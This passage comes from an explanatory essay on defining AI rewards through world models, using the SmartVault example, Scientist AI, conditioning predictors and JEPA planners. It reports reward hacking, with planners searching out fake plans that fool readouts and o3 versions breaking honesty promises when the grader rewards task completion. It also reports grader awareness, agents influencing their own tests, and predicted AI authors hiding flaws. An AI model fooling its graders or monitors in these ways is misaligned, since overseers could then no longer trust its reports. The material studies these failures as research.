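But with another planner, the same change lowered success at pushing a T-shaped block. 35.4 percent of that planner's moves were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7 percent for the first planner. Restricting a search to moves like those in the training data may therefore help more than weakening it, although this rules out the unfamiliar plans that might give a strong planner its advantage.

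Planners can also look only a few steps ahead, which gives prediction errors less time to build up, and replan after every step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated balancing task, and suggests that planning this way is probably why. However, a planner that looks ten seconds ahead can't prepare for a theft tomorrow.

### Held-out readouts and retraining

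People can keep some readouts out of the reward and use them only to check the chosen plan. If a second readout catches 99 percent of the fakes that the first misses, the expected number of undetected fakes among a million plans falls from 10 to 0.1. The drop will be smaller if the two readouts share weaknesses, and two probes trained on the same labels will probably share many.

If the planner responds to each rejection by submitting another fake, a check that catches 99 percent of fakes has about an even chance of letting one through within 69 attempts. Retrying this way makes the check part of the search. To keep the check independent, people have to stop and investigate when it rejects a plan, which takes time, and they can't use its results to improve the planner.

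Finally, people can retrain the readout on the plans that the search finds. This is much more efficient than random testing. If the readout is wrong about one plan in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 random plans for a 95 percent chance of seeing an error, whereas a search favours plans that the readout wrongly scores highly. In Christiano's 2018 benchmark, people already did a version of this by scoring the action sequences that the system currently rated as promising.

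Retraining also makes earlier safety estimates out of date. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions, so its 2 percent limit doesn't cover actions that a planner proposes. Cao and Bansal note that their own guarantee has a similar problem, because once a filter starts to intervene, the robot makes recovery movements that may be missing from the calibration data. People therefore have to collect new data and recalibrate whenever the planner, filter or model changes.

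They also need correct labels for the new plans. An infrared camera can show whether the wax overheated, so retraining on each mistake can improve the next readout. But if a plan fools every sensor and every person in the SmartVault, people will label it "diamond present", and retraining will teach the readout to approve more plans like it.

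## Does the requirement apply to language-model agents?

In Christiano's 2018 benchmark, the world model, reward function and planner are separate components, so people can define a reward on the world model's contents and hand it to the planner. To build today's strongest agents, developers instead train a single network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever behaviour leads to high-scoring outcomes, such as code that passes its tests. The finished agent may predict the consequences of its actions, but no component is labelled "world model", and the agent doesn't search for high scores under a reward function that people gave it.

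A critic could therefore dismiss the requirement as advice for a kind of system few people are building. Perhaps language-model agents have no world model to understand, or perhaps they have one but people can ignore it and judge the agents' work directly.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach many different goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover this model without looking inside the network.

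The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent observes the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "find the engineer, then ring the bell", or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The agent can be built or trained in any way.

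The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how likely a button is to open a door that closes again afterwards. The agent turns left or right, then presses the button 100 times. If it turned left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it turned right, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. A perfect agent turns whichever way is more likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.7, it turns right for every $k$ up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, so the point where it switches reveals the probability.

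For a transition with true probability $P$, the error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.001, it is at most 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. A very capable agent can therefore treat a rare event as impossible.

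The requirement does not apply to agents that only pursue goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the environment from such an agent's choices. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and less general agents.

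Language-model agents carry out many kinds of long tasks, so the theorem is a good reason to expect that they contain world models, though it doesn't strictly cover them. Richens and colleagues hope to use the theorem for safety, because people can extract more accurate models from more capable agents. Such models would largely satisfy the half of Christiano's requirement that concerns competitive prediction.

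The theorem does much less to show that people could understand the model. The recovered model is a table of transition probabilities between states that somebody listed in advance. If the states are camera frames, people can only define rewards on camera frames. If the states include "the diamond is in the vault", the method works only for an agent that reliably achieves goals stated in those terms, and people can't confirm that it does unless they already know where the diamond is. The table may also be enormous. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so with ten actions the table has 11 trillion entries. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

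### Which model would people be reading?

The term "world model" is ambiguous. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) sorts such models by what they predict. An environment model predicts the observations that would follow any actions the agent might take. An agent model predicts the agent's actions from its observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that actually occur when this agent acts in this environment.

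These models can differ greatly in size. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden switch is on or off. At each step the agent either resets the switch at random or leaves it alone, and a noisy sensor then reports its position. Suppose the sensor is right 80 percent of the time. If it reports "on" after a reset, the switch is on with probability 0.8. Each time the agent then leaves the switch alone and the sensor reports "on" again, the probability rises, first to 0.94, then to 0.985, and so on without end. A complete environment model therefore needs infinitely many states. But the agent never leaves the switch alone more than twice in a row, so a joint model needs only a few states.

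A reward has to be right about actions the agent doesn't usually take, so people who want to define one need an environment model. If they study an agent during its ordinary work, however, they may find a joint model. Suppose an agent that guards the SmartVault has never touched the camera. A joint model can predict the agent's sessions very well with one variable for both "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond", since the two have never differed. People could understand that variable completely and still be unable to use it to penalise tampering.

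### Why not judge the work itself?

Even if an agent contains an environment model, people may not need to read it. Language-model agents work mostly in words and code, which are much easier to judge than a SmartVault's motor commands. A reviewer can run the code, check the sources, read the agent's reasoning and have another model look for mistakes. A company can refuse to run any program that its reviewers don't understand. Judges can also wait for real results, whereas the judges in the SmartVault example have only predicted footage. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but they also show that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly in some circumstances.

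This argument is strong when people can check the results quickly and easily, but weaker when the results take years to appear or the agent can influence the checks, for instance by writing the tests for its own code. It also assumes that an agent trained on people's judgments learns to do the work well rather than just to get approval, and the two can look identical during training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, change what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and see whether its behaviour follows. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers a certain feature $f$ and the developer prefers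 the opposite. They fine-tune another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy's output has the feature, the basic measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{developer doesn't}) - R(\text{developer wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive number means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents have to describe conflicting preferences because, when they described only one party's preference in early experiments, models inferred that the other parties shared it. The documents also have to change the model's beliefs before the test, because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested.

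The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

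| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while the way it resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how often released models behave this way.

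Reading the agent's reasoning helps only if the reasoning refers to the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when there was no reference to grading in the prompt or the model's reasoning. More varied training may not help either, because a model that correctly anticipates every grader will score well under all of them.

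These results weaken the case for judging outputs alone, but they don't show that rewards read from a world model would be better. A network trained on such a reward could learn to pursue a high readout instead of the diamond, and Christiano's plan relied on separate reliability techniques to prevent unintended goals like this. When a grader can be fooled, training favours agents that fool it. A correct readout would remove that incentive by showing the grader what really happened.

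### Predictors without planners

Another way to avoid the requirement is to keep the predictor and give up planning. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask whether people could use a predictor safely and competitively without access to its latent knowledge. They accept that planning with a predictor would probably require that access. Instead, they propose conditioning, in which users supply some observations and ask the predictor what else they would observe if those were real. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report the researcher would write a year later. An accurate prediction would deliver a year of research at once, without anyone having to define a reward.

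But users can condition the predictor only on observations, such as "the camera shows a diamond", and not on facts, such as "the diamond is in the vault". The predictor then infers whatever hidden circumstances make the observation likely, and these may surprise the user. In one of the paper's examples, a predictor is conditioned on the observation that Evan Hubinger is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it may infer that he is returning home to family, but if its data show that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there has been an earthquake.

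The most serious danger is that the predictor will predict the output of another AI. Suppose AI systems write 5 percent of the research reports in the predicted future, but are 50 times as likely as people to write an outstanding one. A user who asks for an outstanding report will then get a prediction of an AI's report 72 percent of the time. If that AI would hide a flaw in its work, an accurate predictor will reproduce the flaw. Hubinger and colleagues suggest choosing observations that make a human author much more likely. However, the author's identity is a latent variable, and an AI could imitate the signs of human authorship. Users therefore need to understand less of the model than someone defining a reward would, but they still need to know whether the predicted author is human, which they can't determine from observations.

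Hubinger and colleagues expect the approach to produce human-level and slightly superhuman work, and consider it the safest known way to do so. But they are unsure whether a model still behaves as a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Today's agents get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, so a pure predictor might not compete with them.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build a predictor whose answers are about facts from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this predictor as Scientist AI, a question-answering system with no goals. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design.

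The Predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and gives the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model instead gives probabilities for which words come next.

LawZero plans to train the Predictor on data rewritten to separate facts from claims. The data will present measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim made by a particular source. When a guard writes "the diamond is safe", the data records only that the guard wrote this. Whether the diamond is safe becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor must use as one possible explanation of the guard's words.

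A second component, the Explainer, proposes further latent statements that bear on a question. The Predictor estimates the probability of each possibility $z$ and of the answer $y$ given $z$, then combines them:

$$P(y) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(y \mid z).$$

Suppose the Predictor assigns probability 0.3 to the camera feed being fake, and probability to the diamond being safe of 0.05 if the feed is fake and 0.98 if it is genuine. These figures imply that the diamond is safe with probability 0.70. If the Predictor's direct answer is 0.95, training penalises the inconsistency.

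Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. LawZero also wants to use the Predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems, including language-model agents. People would define harm in plain statements, so the guardrail is close to a reward on latent variables, except that it is used as a veto and isn't maximised.

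Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. They argue that training would then not encourage it to develop goals of its own, and they prove a bound on the risk that it develops them anyway. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share, before training, of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training loss, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. The argument that $R$ is small applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse.

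On understandability, the Predictor's answers are in a form that people can use, but it could still turn out to be a human simulator, for which "the diamond is in the vault" means only that a careful observer would think so. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor uses the same language for everything, so the meaning of a statement about the diamond has to fit with statements about lenses, photographs and thieves. That should rule out many wrong meanings. They acknowledge that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the network may also contain knowledge that it can't express in statements.

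It is too early to tell whether the Predictor would be competitive. Bengio and colleagues list what rewriting the data must achieve but don't give a complete method, and their accuracy results hold in the limit as data and computation grow without bound. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Ordinary language models already have some of the consistency that LawZero wants. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for a probability directly and then for the quantities needed to calculate it. The direct and calculated probabilities differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but by considerably more for several other models. In every model, larger differences went with larger errors, so people could use the differences to spot unreliable answers without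 knowing the correct ones. However, the questions contained only honest evidence, and a human simulator could also pass this consistency check.

Like the verifier in guaranteed safe AI, a guardrail has to understand the plans it checks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* grants that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted system, since the guardrail would have similar abilities and probably cost about as much to run. One possible answer is that a predictor only evaluates plans, so something else still has to propose them.

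### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, wants to replace language models altogether. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun considers them a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI. LeCun's architecture, which dates from 2022, has the same separate parts as Christiano's benchmark. An encoder turns observations into a latent state $z$, a predictor $F$ computes how each action would change it, and a cost function $C$ scores the predicted states. The planner looks for the actions that give the lowest total cost:

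$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat z_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = F(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

The encoder and predictor form a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It learns to predict its own latent states rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as fluttering leaves.

These models are improving quickly on small control problems. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports success on 89.7 percent of tasks that involve physical contact, up from 28.6 percent for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2 percent of long tasks, up from 10.9 percent. *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) reports an average of 96.5 percent on four standard tasks, but only 73.8 percent on a new test whose conditions differ from those in training. These results are not evidence that such a model could compete with language-model agents at software or research.

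A world model can also predict well without enabling a planner to reach distant goals. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) trained a small JEPA on Super Mario Bros. It predicted the game well, and a planner could use it to move Mario to within five pixels of nearby targets. But when the target was farther away, Mario couldn't reliably jump over the first major obstacle. The planner scored predicted states by their similarity to a picture of the target, which is a poor guide when the route passes through states that look quite different.

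Goals given as pictures create a further problem for rewards, because a driver with a new destination has no recording of the view there. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) tested driving models by giving them the camera views actually recorded at the destination, which is a sensible way to test a world model. With 8,192 candidate routes, the planner came within an average of 2.8 metres of points 20 metres away.

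LeCun's architecture would allow a better cost function, one that measures whether the diamond itself is safe. But training a JEPA doesn't label its latent variables, and it may discard details that the reward depends on, like the movable block in the maze experiment. The architecture could use the reward that Christiano wanted, but people would still need a way to learn enough about the latent state to write it.

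A language model can have separate parts for predicting and for choosing actions. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds two small sets of trainable weights to a single network that processes images and text. The network uses one set to predict how its latent state will change and the other to choose actions. With a reward head like Dreamer's, the agent can then practise on imagined futures.

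Across five kinds of visual task, this agent succeeded 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the best method that used the same network without a world model. But that method was much better at navigation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60 percent with no training on the tasks. The reward head also learns from scores that the environment provides after each action, and a real vault doesn't provide such scores.
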